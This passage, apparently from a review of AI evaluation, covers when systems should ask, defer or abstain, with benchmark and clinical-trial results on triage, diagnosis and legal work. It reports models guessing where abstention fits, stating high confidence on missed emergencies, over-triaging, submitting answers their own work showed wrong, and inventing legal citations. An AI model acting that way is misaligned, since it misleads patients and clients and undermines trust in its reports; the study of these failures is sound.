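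The same models could usually recognise a better approach. When shown four replies to an uncertain preference, two of which were acceptable, they picked an acceptable one 82.4% of the time, but only 36.9% of the replies they wrote themselves were acceptable. A multiple-choice test would therefore have made them look much more careful than they were.

A model can also give a real preference too much weight. In an example from *PersEvalBench* (2026), a woman with severe social anxiety needs private one-to-one appointments and once added that she would prefer a female practitioner if possible. She now urgently needs a dermatologist. A model that searches first for female doctors puts a mild preference ahead of her medical need and her need for private appointments. Some correct information doesn't belong in the reply at all. For example, *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) penalises a hotel recommendation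 that brings up the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery.

The settlement test could include a third seller, whose file contains no clue about what she wants, to penalise presumption. Suppose a reply scores 1 point for acting on a correct guess, 0 for asking, and −3 for acting on a wrong guess. If a model has probability *p* of guessing correctly, its expected score from guessing is *p* − 3(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 3, so guessing would score better than asking only if *p* were above 75%. Without the penalty, a model would lose nothing by guessing every time. The score for hidden intents in *π-Bench* has no such penalty, because the user has to supply the answer after either a wrong guess or no attempt.

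A model could also avoid guessing by telling the third seller to accept if she needs the money soon and to hold out if her reputation with other hotels matters more. That would be good advice for her, but the same answer should earn less credit when given to the first two sellers, because their files already show which condition applies.

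## Testing when a system asks, defers or declines to decide

In the settlement test, a model lost 3 points for a wrong guess about what the third seller wanted, so it did better to ask unless it was at least 75% sure. By the same reasoning, a system should hand over a decision when the expected loss from getting it wrong is greater than the loss from handing it over.

### How sure is sure enough

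Suppose a model reviews contracts for a law firm. A mistake costs the firm 100 on average, and a question to one of its lawyers costs 5 in her time. If the model's chance of error is *e*, the cost of an error is *L* and the cost of asking is *c*, it should ask when

$$eL > c, \quad\text{or}\quad e > \frac{c}{L}$$

Here the threshold is 5/100, or 5%, so a model should go ahead if it is more than 95% sure and ask if it is less sure. If the client could lose her house because of a mistake, *L* might be 1,000, and the threshold would fall to 0.5%.

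This version of the rule assumes that the lawyer is always right. If she is wrong 3% of the time, her mistakes add 3 to the expected cost of asking, and the threshold rises to 8%. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, derives the same rule for a small language model that can pass its work to a larger one. The formula assumes that the helper is equally reliable on every question, which is doubtful for people. A lawyer who is wrong on 3% of all questions might be wrong on 20% of the questions that are hard for a good model. On those questions, the model should ask only if its own chance of error is above 25%.

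Asking a busy lawyer also costs more. If her answer will not arrive until tomorrow and the delay costs the firm another 10, a question costs 15 in total. The threshold is then 15%, even if she is always right.

The hard part is estimating *e*. Shaikh's main conclusion is that better estimates of the chance of error matter more than a cleverer rule for using them. One common substitute for an estimate is to ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if it never changes. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) tested this in *Unanimously Wrong* with a small model on medical exam questions. The model gave the same answer all eight times on 746 questions, and 100 of those answers were wrong.

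### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has only a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so a model scores best by always guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

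Two hypothetical models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first responds "I don't know" to the other 30, while the second guesses and gets 6 of them right. The second model scores higher on accuracy, 76% to 70%, although it makes 24 mistakes and the first makes none. At the law firm's prices, those 24 mistakes would cost 2,400, while referring the other 30 questions to a lawyer would cost 150.

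Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, *t*, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A model with probability *p* of being right then expects

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. At a target of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The paper prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The guesser's score on the 100 questions falls to 76 − 72, or 4, and the cautious model keeps its 70. To match the law firm's 5% threshold, the target would be 0.95 and the penalty 19.

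Stating the target matters because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. Some school exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, also took off marks for wrong answers and told students so. Kalai and colleagues also want the targets added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on, since a separate test of honesty would have little influence if the main ones still rewarded guessing. They acknowledge that the scheme ignores how serious an error is. It also has only three outcomes, while a lawyer who can't answer yet would usually ask a question or explain what the answer depends on.

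AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced in 2025, tests whether models decline questions they cannot properly answer. According to Wang, Wang and Yang, it showed that leading models almost never declined when they should have, and that training models to reason at length made them worse at declining. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) offers a likely explanation. Developers usually train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers, which does nothing to discourage guessing and often makes a model's confidence a poorer guide to its accuracy. The models tested in AbstentionBench are more than a year old, so the results may not describe current ones.

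### Gaps that appear during the work

Professionals often discover what they need to ask only after they have started. *HiL-Bench* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Scale AI, tests whether AI agents notice missing information as they work. Trained annotators put three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks from existing benchmarks, 150 involving software and 150 involving databases.

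About 42% of the gaps are missing facts. For example, a request for a count of "quick pit stops" in a motor-racing database doesn't define "quick." Another 36% are phrases with several reasonable meanings, and 22% are contradictions, such as naming southern California schools in a request for statistics on northern ones.

An agent can ask a simulated human questions at any time. A language model compares each question with a list of the facts missing from the task. It returns the relevant fact if the question is specific enough, and "irrelevant question" if it isn't. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never passed it without asking, so lucky guesses should rarely help.

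Many gaps become visible only when the agent looks through the code or data. Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 11% of the gaps when it had only the written request for each database task, and 61% when it could explore the database.

HiL-Bench scores an agent's questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision and recall in the same way as NOHARM's F1 score. Precision is the share of questions that target a gap, and recall is the share of gaps that the questions resolve. Suppose a task has five gaps and an agent asks fifty questions, four of which each resolve a different gap, while the rest target none. Its recall is 80%, but its precision is only 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%. A plain average would be 44%, but Ask-F1 stays closer to the smaller number.

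Ask-F1 stops agents from scoring well by asking about everything, but it also treats precision and recall as equally important, which they may not be. An agent that asks 25 questions and resolves all five gaps has an Ask-F1 of 33%. One that asks two questions, each of which resolves a gap, and misses the other three gaps scores 57%. If each missed gap carries a penalty of 100 and each question a penalty of 5, the first agent's total penalty is 125 and the second's is 310, despite its higher Ask-F1.

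Trinh and colleagues also measured how often agents finished the tasks, counting a task as passed if any of three attempts succeeded:

| Model | Database tasks, all facts given | Database tasks, agent must ask | Software tasks, all facts given | Software tasks, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
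| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

These models could do most of the work when they had the facts, but they rarely obtained all the facts themselves. The drop in performance looks especially steep because one unresolved gap fails a task, as with KWBench's pass-or-zero rule.

The models also failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.4 asked too few questions and resolved only 23% of the gaps, although more than half of its questions were on target. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 59%, but about two-thirds of its questions were off target. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence in its own work that the answer was wrong.

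Of the models Trinh and colleagues added later, GPT-5.5 passed 29% of all tasks and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 27%. The results don't include the current leading models or any human engineers. Every task contains gaps, so HiL-Bench can't measure how often an agent would interrupt someone over a request that was already complete. A simple control would be to give agents the complete tasks and still let them ask questions.

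Trinh and colleagues then trained an open model, Qwen3 32B, to ask better questions. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final bonus based on the share of gaps it had found. Its precision, recall and pass rate all improved on tasks held back from training. Training on either database or software tasks also improved its questions on the other, which suggests it had learned something more general than a list of things to ask about one kind of task.

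If we ignore the final bonus, asking a question raises the agent's average reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A developer who wanted the agent to interrupt people less could raise this threshold by increasing the penalty for irrelevant questions.

### Several agents and one busy person

The simulated human in HiL-Bench is always free and answers immediately. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026), several agents share one person, who is available only some of the time and can answer one question at a time. The study is mostly mathematical. In each period, an agent can search old records for a missing fact or work on the parts of its task that don't depend on that fact. It can also leave a question waiting for the person while it does either. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry a penalty.

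An agent with other work to do should sometimes ask sooner. Suppose an agent is buying parts for a manager and doesn't know the longest delivery time she will accept. If it still has to compare suppliers' prices, it can ask her straight away and do the comparison while it waits. If it has nothing left to do, it may be better off checking her earlier orders first. In one worked case, the chance that the manager ends up answering a question rises from 50% to 75% when the agent has one extra piece of work, although the agent behaves optimally either way. A test that marked agents down for each question would therefore penalize good planning.

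The order in which a person should answer agents' questions also depends on who else is waiting, so no priority score calculated from one task alone can always give the right order. Wang, Liu and Wang work through an example in which agent A has an urgent task and a 75% chance of finding its answer in the records, while agent B has a less urgent task and a 10% chance. If only those two are waiting, the manager should answer A first. If agent C joins them with a question that only the manager can answer, she should start with B, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, which leaves her free for C.

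Wang, Liu and Wang therefore calculate how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. If the manager is available half the time, whichever agent she answers second waits an extra two periods on average. If two stalled tasks cost 4 and 1 per period of delay, she should answer the one that costs 4 first. The other task's extra wait then adds an average cost of 2. In 864 simulated cases, a policy based on these pairwise costs came, on average, within 0.07% of the lowest possible cost. Its costs were on average 18 to 31% lower than those of three standard rules for deciding when to ask.

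The policy also had the lowest average cost when language-model agents carried out purchasing tasks. But the mathematics assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the system already knows how likely each search is to succeed. An office would have to estimate how accurate the answers are and how likely each search is to succeed, and a tired manager with twenty questions waiting may well answer less carefully.

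### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

Triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, is the most familiar kind of escalation in medicine. Under-triage means recommending less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means recommending more urgent care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health service for the public, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published an independent test of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026).

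Researchers wrote two versions of each of 30 scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and another that added findings such as blood tests. They then made 16 variations of each version by changing the patient's race and sex, adding obstacles such as a lack of insurance, and having a friend or relative play down the symptoms. For each of the 960 resulting messages, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the correct levels.

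ChatGPT Health under-triaged clear emergencies in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), telling those patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home in 83 of 128 responses, but it sent none of them to the emergency department.

The 51.6% figure comes from only four vignettes, about either a worsening asthma attack or diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. None of another 128 responses, about stroke, meningitis, severe allergic reactions and tears in the main artery, under-triaged the patient. The result is a good reason to worry about how ChatGPT Health handles asthma, but it doesn't show that the system would miss half of all emergencies.

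Other results suggest that irrelevant details could change the advice. A man who had thought about taking a lot of pills got a banner with a crisis line in all 16 variations of his message, but the banner never appeared when the researchers added normal blood test results. In borderline cases, reassurance from friends or family raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected to the way the test collected answers. ChatGPT Health had to give a single letter and could not ask questions, which is not how most patients use a chatbot. The researchers ran the same vignettes, without the 16 variations, on six other leading models. On the four emergency vignettes, the rate of under-triage depended heavily on the format:

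| Format | Under-triage of the four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|
| Original message, one letter | 17% |
| Message rewritten in a patient's words, free answer | 50% |
| Message rewritten in a patient's words, one letter | 21% |

Every error in the free answers was advice that the LLM judges scored as "within 24 to 48 hours". But much of that advice told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood-sugar reading was high. Across all 60 vignettes, 60% of the free answers gave advice that depended on something the patient had yet to check or report. A physician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe and did not agree that the asthma case clearly needed an emergency department.

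This reply weakens the original figure but doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test it. They acknowledge that the models may have given different advice in different formats, so scoring may not explain the whole gap. They recommend writing the patient's answers in advance, so that a model can ask its questions before anyone scores its recommendation.

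Later tests have found lower rates of under-triage, though with different products and cases. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, under-triaged 12.5% of the emergencies in the original vignettes. All of its errors came when it was given only the symptoms. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested breathing problems and found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%.

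OpenAI has also updated its models since the original study. In June 2026 it said that the free version of ChatGPT now performed about as well as its leading models on the company's own health tests (Southern, 2026, *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT*).

### Why both kinds of error matter

A test that counted only missed emergencies would give full marks to a system that sent everyone to hospital. Measuring overall accuracy doesn't solve this problem. Six models averaged 89% in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, but half of the 50 vignettes were emergencies, so a system that labelled every case an emergency would have scored 50%. HealthBench's averages can also hide missed emergencies, and g-AMIE never has to decide whether to refer a case, since every case goes to a physician.

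Weilnhammer and colleagues measured both kinds of error in psychiatry. They gave 15 chatbots messages based on 112 vignettes at four levels of urgency. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies, or 5.5%. But 763 of their 786 errors across all levels were over-triage. Chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more.

The chatbots were all fairly good at telling which cases were more urgent. They differed mainly in where they set the thresholds between urgency levels. For each chatbot, the researchers worked out a simple correction, such as treating one of its levels as the level below, and applied it to newly written messages about the same cases. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies than before. The correction might work less well on new patients, but the improvement suggests that a good part of the problem was the thresholds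 rather than a lack of medical knowledge.

Some of the errors are also debatable, because two clinicians who rated the same vignette chose the same level only 63% of the time. The chatbots' stated confidence did not help identify mistakes, since they reported high confidence in about 96% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies.

### When the threshold changes

A system that is best at one threshold may not be best at another. Suppose two systems triage the same 1,000 patients. The more cautious one misses 1 emergency and sends 300 people to hospital unnecessarily, while the other misses 5 and sends 50 unnecessarily. If a missed emergency counts as 100 points of harm and an unnecessary visit as 5, the cautious system totals 1,600 points and the other 750. If a missed emergency counts as 1,000 points, the totals are 2,500 and 5,250, so the cautious system is better. A hospital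 that relies on a published ranking could therefore buy the wrong system if the ranking weighs these errors differently than the hospital does.

In training, too, a fixed penalty for wrong answers teaches a model one trade-off between answering and declining, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. The model can instead state its probability of being right, and each user can set the threshold for answering. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trains for this by averaging the reward over all possible thresholds. If the thresholds count equally, a stated probability *p* earns 2*p* − *p*² when the answer is right and −*p*² when it is wrong.

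Under this formula, a model gets the highest expected score by reporting its actual chance of being right. If that chance is 80%, its expected score is 0.64 points if it reports 80%, but only 0.60 if it reports certainty. A benchmark could use the same formula to score stated probabilities, then report missed and needless escalations at several thresholds. A hospital and a law firm could then each use the results for the threshold that best matches how harmful each kind of error is to them.

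A hospital needs to check a threshold on its own cases, even if the threshold suits its costs. Trusting the model whenever all eight answers agreed would have been wrong 13.4% of the time on the exam questions that Wang, Wang and Yang used, and 79.0% of the time on a set of expert-level medical questions.

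## Trials and observation in real practice

Vignettes and simulated clients are tidier than practice. A real patient's record has gaps, and nobody has chosen its contents to raise a particular issue. People also give misleading reasons for seeking help. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes two patients at a Boston clinic who booked for one complaint but really wanted to discuss another, which was related to pregnancy in one case and mental health in the other.

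Practice also adds real consequences, such as whether the patient recovers or the client wins. These outcomes can look like the ideal reference standard because they are what patients and clients care about.

### Good decisions can end badly

A single outcome is weak evidence of whether the decision behind it was good. The furniture maker with plenty of cash was probably right to refuse the hotel chain's offer, and she had a 70% chance of winning at trial. If ten sellers in her position refuse, about three will lose in court, although all ten made a good decision.

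Bad decisions can also go unnoticed because of luck. Suppose one in ten patients with a certain kind of headache has a bleed in the brain. A doctor who sends them all home without an examination will be right nine times out of ten.

In law, a strong brief can lose because the facts are against the client. Suppose average briefs win 30% of a certain kind of appeal and excellent ones win 40%. The excellent briefs still lose most of the time, and a researcher would need about 350 appeals with each type of brief to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The best lawyers may also take the hardest cases, which lowers their win rates. Researchers can avoid that problem by assigning cases at random, but they still need a large sample.

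### Why trials need so many patients

The rarer the outcome, the more people a trial needs. If a fraction *p*₁ of patients come to harm in one group and *p*₂ in the other, the number needed in each group is roughly

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

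Suppose an AI system reduces serious harm from 2% of patients to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to detect this reduction. With groups of that size, researchers would expect 216 patients to suffer serious harm without the system and 162 with it. With 1,000 in each group, they would expect 20 and 15, and chance alone often produces a gap of five.

Trials of tools for doctors usually need even more patients, because they assign doctors, rather than patients, to the groups. One doctor's patients tend to have similar results, so a hundred of them provide less information than a hundred patients with different doctors. Multiplying the sample size by 1.5 is a typical allowance for this, and raises it to about 16,200 patients in each group.

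Even a trial of that size measures only an average effect and doesn't show which decisions were good. Researchers therefore often ask experts to judge individual decisions as well. This takes far fewer cases but has the same problems as panels and rubrics.

### Second opinions on emergency patients

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026) compared OpenAI's o1 series with physicians in six experiments, five based on written cases and one on real emergency patients.

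The model mostly did better than physicians on the written cases. On five cases about how to manage a patient, o1-preview had a median score of 89%, compared with 34% for physicians using ordinary references and 41% for physicians who could also use GPT-4. It listed the correct diagnosis in 78.3% of 143 difficult published cases. On 20 teaching cases, 78 of its 80 responses earned full marks for reasoning, compared with 28 of 80 for attending physicians. But it did not include significantly more of the dangerous diagnoses a doctor must not miss, which is the part of the test closest to issue-spotting.

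In the last experiment, the researchers randomly selected 76 patients from a Boston emergency department. Using only the written record, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three points in each patient's care. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess whether a list came from a person or a model, one answered "can't tell" 84% of the time and the other 94%.

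| Lists with the correct or a very close diagnosis | At triage | After seeing the emergency doctor | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 67.1% | 72.4% | 81.6% |
| Physician 1 | 55.3% | 61.8% | 78.9% |
| Physician 2 | 50.0% | 52.6% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was largest at triage, when doctors know least about the patient. It was right about 51 patients, and the two physicians were right about 42 and 38. By admission, it led the better physician by only two patients.

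This is stronger evidence than the written cases, because nobody had tidied the records for a test. However, the physicians specialized in internal medicine, not emergency medicine, and they could not see or speak to the patients. Emergency doctors also spend much of their effort deciding how urgently to treat someone and where, which a list of diagnoses doesn't measure. In *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026), Adam Rodman, one of the study's leaders, cautions that good diagnoses on real records do not mean deploying the model would improve care.

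Results in the PrIME-LLM study, published the same month, looked much worse. Models failed to produce an appropriate initial list of diagnoses more than 80% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the scoring. In the *Science* study, a list with the right disease and four poor suggestions would succeed, but under PrIME-LLM's rule, a single wrong entry fails the list. The *Science* study also included a comparison with two physicians, both of whom missed the diagnosis at triage more often than the model did. Without that comparison, the model would look unreliable, because it missed the diagnosis in a third of patients.

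### Alerts in Kenyan clinics

Vyonne Njeri, who treats patients at a clinic in Nairobi, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold. Then a yellow alert on her computer prompted her to check his heart. She heard a whooshing sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect, according to Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026).

Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics, uses a tool called AI Consult. GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during the visit and responds with a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concerns, and yellow means the clinician can choose to open advice. Red marks a serious problem, which the clinician has to acknowledge before continuing. This is close to a direct test of issue-spotting, because nobody asks the model about a particular problem.

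*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) studied 39,849 visits to 15 of the clinics after Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. Physicians reviewed the notes from 5,666 of these visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The reduction in treatment errors amounts to one fewer in every 14 visits, which implies that about 49% of visits included a treatment error with the tool, compared with about 57% without it.

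Two physicians who reviewed the same visit often disagreed about whether it contained an error (kappa of 0.22 to 0.29). Random disagreement would tend to hide a difference between the groups rather than create one. The reviewers saw only the notes, which is a more serious concern because clinicians with the tool wrote longer ones. A clinician who recorded an examination more fully could appear to have made fewer errors without having examined the patient more carefully. OpenAI also funded the study and took part in the analysis.

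At first, clinicians with the tool left a red alert unresolved in 35 to 40% of visits. The share was about the same for clinicians without the tool, for whom the system generated alerts but did not show them. Penda then improved the tool's reliability, offered coaching, and showed clinicians how they compared with their colleagues. The share fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the alerts and stayed at 40% for the others. The reduction in treatment errors was 4.3% in the first month, which could easily have been chance, and 12.7% afterwards. Clinicians also began to trigger fewer red alerts, so they may have been learning from earlier ones.

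Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could be due to chance. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was a misleading measure of quality. Those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

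A mostly different group of researchers then ran a formal trial with 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report that 2.2% of patients had a treatment failure within 14 days with AI, and 2.0% without it. Treatment failures included returning with unresolved symptoms or needing unplanned emergency care.

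After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Michigan Public reports this as a 23% decrease in failures, although the unadjusted rate was slightly higher with AI. The adjustment is reasonable because the two groups' patients were spread differently across the clinics. At one clinic, the AI group saw 1,088 patients and the other group 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at the first clinic were sicker, the unadjusted comparison would make the tool look worse than it is. But the confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that the tool prevented any failures.

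The trial was also too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had designed it to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, which would require the tool to prevent half of all failures. One of the researchers, Bilal Mateen, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits and rated the diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly in the AI group. Clinicians could copy the tool's suggestions into their notes, so the higher ratings may partly reflect better-written notes. Agweyu and colleagues found no clear improvement in how clinicians handled several problems, including high blood pressure, malnutrition and antibiotics for fever. However, some of these problems had few cases, so the study could have missed a real improvement.

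The panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It judged 91.8% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases. Clinicians fully followed or fully rejected the advice in 427 cases, so at least 289 of the 716 unjustified responses came from clinicians who followed part of it. As in NOHARM's study of physicians, clinicians often left good advice out of the final plan.

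Unlike the earlier study, the trial added no incentives to use the tool. This makes it a better guide to what happens when a clinic simply installs such a tool, but it may underestimate what the tool could do with coaching.

### AMIE with real patients

The Boston study of AMIE, Google's conversational system, was a first check of whether doctors could safely use it with real patients. The study had no comparison group. One hundred patients typed their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before an urgent-care appointment. AMIE asked questions and suggested possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit, and the clinic's staff sent the transcript to whoever would see the patient. A physician watched every conversation live and could stop it.

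The supervising physicians never had to stop any of the 100 conversations, but with a sample that small, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be as high as about 3%. The physicians added comments on three occasions, once to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care. The patients were a fairly low-risk group, because clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnancy, mental-health complaints and people without a suitable computer.

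Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues checked the patients' records eight weeks after the visit. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included the final diagnosis, or something very close, in 90% of cases, and its first suggestion was right in 56%. But no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 of the 98 cases they analysed, so it often rested on the opinion of a clinician who might have already read AMIE's list. If the clinician adopted a mistaken suggestion, the study could count it as correct. In the 46 cases that a test had confirmed, AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower but still high.

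Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They found no significant difference in the safety or appropriateness of the management plans, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and better value for money. Studies with actors could easily miss these weaknesses, since nobody has to carry out the plan.

AMIE and the Boston clinicians received equal ratings, whereas AMIE had outscored physicians on most scales when actors played the patients. The equal ratings may not mean AMIE performed worse, because the Boston clinicians had an advantage the earlier physicians lacked. They met the patient after AMIE had finished, could often examine the patient in person, and usually had AMIE's transcript. Among those who had read the transcript and completed a survey, 57% thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did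 during the visit.

### Law students working with AI

Daniel Schwarcz of the University of Minnesota and colleagues have run three randomized trials of AI in legal work. All three used law students and set assignments, so the results could not affect real clients.

In the first trial, described in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) gave some students GPT-4 and graded the work without knowing who had used it. They found large and consistent gains in speed, but only slight and uneven gains in quality. According to Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds*, 60 students completed four tasks each, and those with GPT-4 took 12 to 32% less time, depending on the task.

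The second trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), compared no AI with two newer tools, o1-preview and Vincent AI (a legal tool that bases its answers on legal sources). According to Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025), 127 students each completed two tasks under each condition, including client emails, contracts and memos. The researchers graded the work on accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism.

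LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025) reports that both tools improved quality in four of the six tasks. Productivity also rose on five tasks, with significant gains of 50 to 130%. A gain of 100% could mean producing equally good work in half the time.

The tools differed in how often they led students to include invented material, such as nonexistent cases. A 2025 version of *AI-Powered Lawyering* reports that o1-preview deepened students' analysis but introduced some inventions, while work done with Vincent contained about as many as work done without AI. *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release from Vincent's owner, vLex, advertises that work done with Vincent contained even fewer than work done without AI. It reports 11 inventions for o1-preview. Students completed about 250 assignments with that model, so at most about 4% contained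 an invention. Errors this rare would barely change an average grade, but a single invented case in a court filing can get a lawyer sanctioned.

Some lawyers worry that students who rely on AI will not learn to reason for themselves. The third trial, which Minnesota Law's *Research Insights* credits to Schwarcz and three colleagues, tested this concern. About 100 students used Gemini 2.5 Pro, one group from the start and the other only for final editing, according to Midwest Frontier AI. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that using AI early did not reduce students' later understanding of the legal principles, and that AI improved overall performance by nearly 60%. Schwarcz said in an interview for the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* that the early users even did better on later work done without AI. He also warned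 that using AI to revise work carries risks.

These results are encouraging for legal writing but are weaker evidence about judgment. A grader in the second trial might have rewarded a student for noticing an unmentioned problem, but none of the five grading categories specifically required students to do so. The students also had no real client whose goals they could misunderstand.

### Whether benchmark scores predict results in practice

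To test directly whether a benchmark predicts performance in practice, researchers would run several models on it, use each model in similar clinics or law firms, and check whether the best scorers also did best there. None of these clinical and legal studies did that, so their evidence is indirect. The Kenyan studies used only GPT-4o, for example, and the legal trials did not compare the tools' benchmark scores with their effect on students' work.

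Some evidence suggests that benchmarks differ in how well they predict performance with real patients. OpenAI's o1 did better than GPT-4o on the emergency patients, and o1-preview had done well on the written cases. But o1-preview scored lower than GPT-4o on the script concordance tests, so a hospital relying on those tests might have chosen the weaker model for second opinions. The comparison is imperfect, since o1 and o1-preview are different versions and judging one new fact is a different task from listing diagnoses.

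A model's score also may not predict how well professionals will do when they use the model. On six diagnostic cases in the *Science* study, GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%. Physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, and those without it scored 74%. In Kenya, the reduction in treatment errors roughly tripled after the first month, although the clinics were using the same model. Much of that change probably came from the coaching and from improvements to the tool around the model, so no benchmark score for GPT-4o could have predicted it.

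Trials are also slow compared with the release of new models. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and was published a year later, when GPT-4o already had several successors. A trial comparing five models on patient outcomes would need tens of thousands of patients, and all five models might be obsolete by the time it ended.

Penda's silent mode offers a cheaper design. Korom and colleagues found that physicians saw a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis, 35.3% of those ending in yellow and 20.5% of those ending in green. The signals therefore tracked quality, whether or not the clinician could see them. A clinic could run several models silently on the same visits, have physicians review a sample, and compare each model's success at finding errors with its benchmark scores. Because errors are far more common than serious harm,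 a few hundred reviewed errors might be enough to separate good models from poor ones. The clinic would still need a trial to learn whether its staff would act on the alerts.
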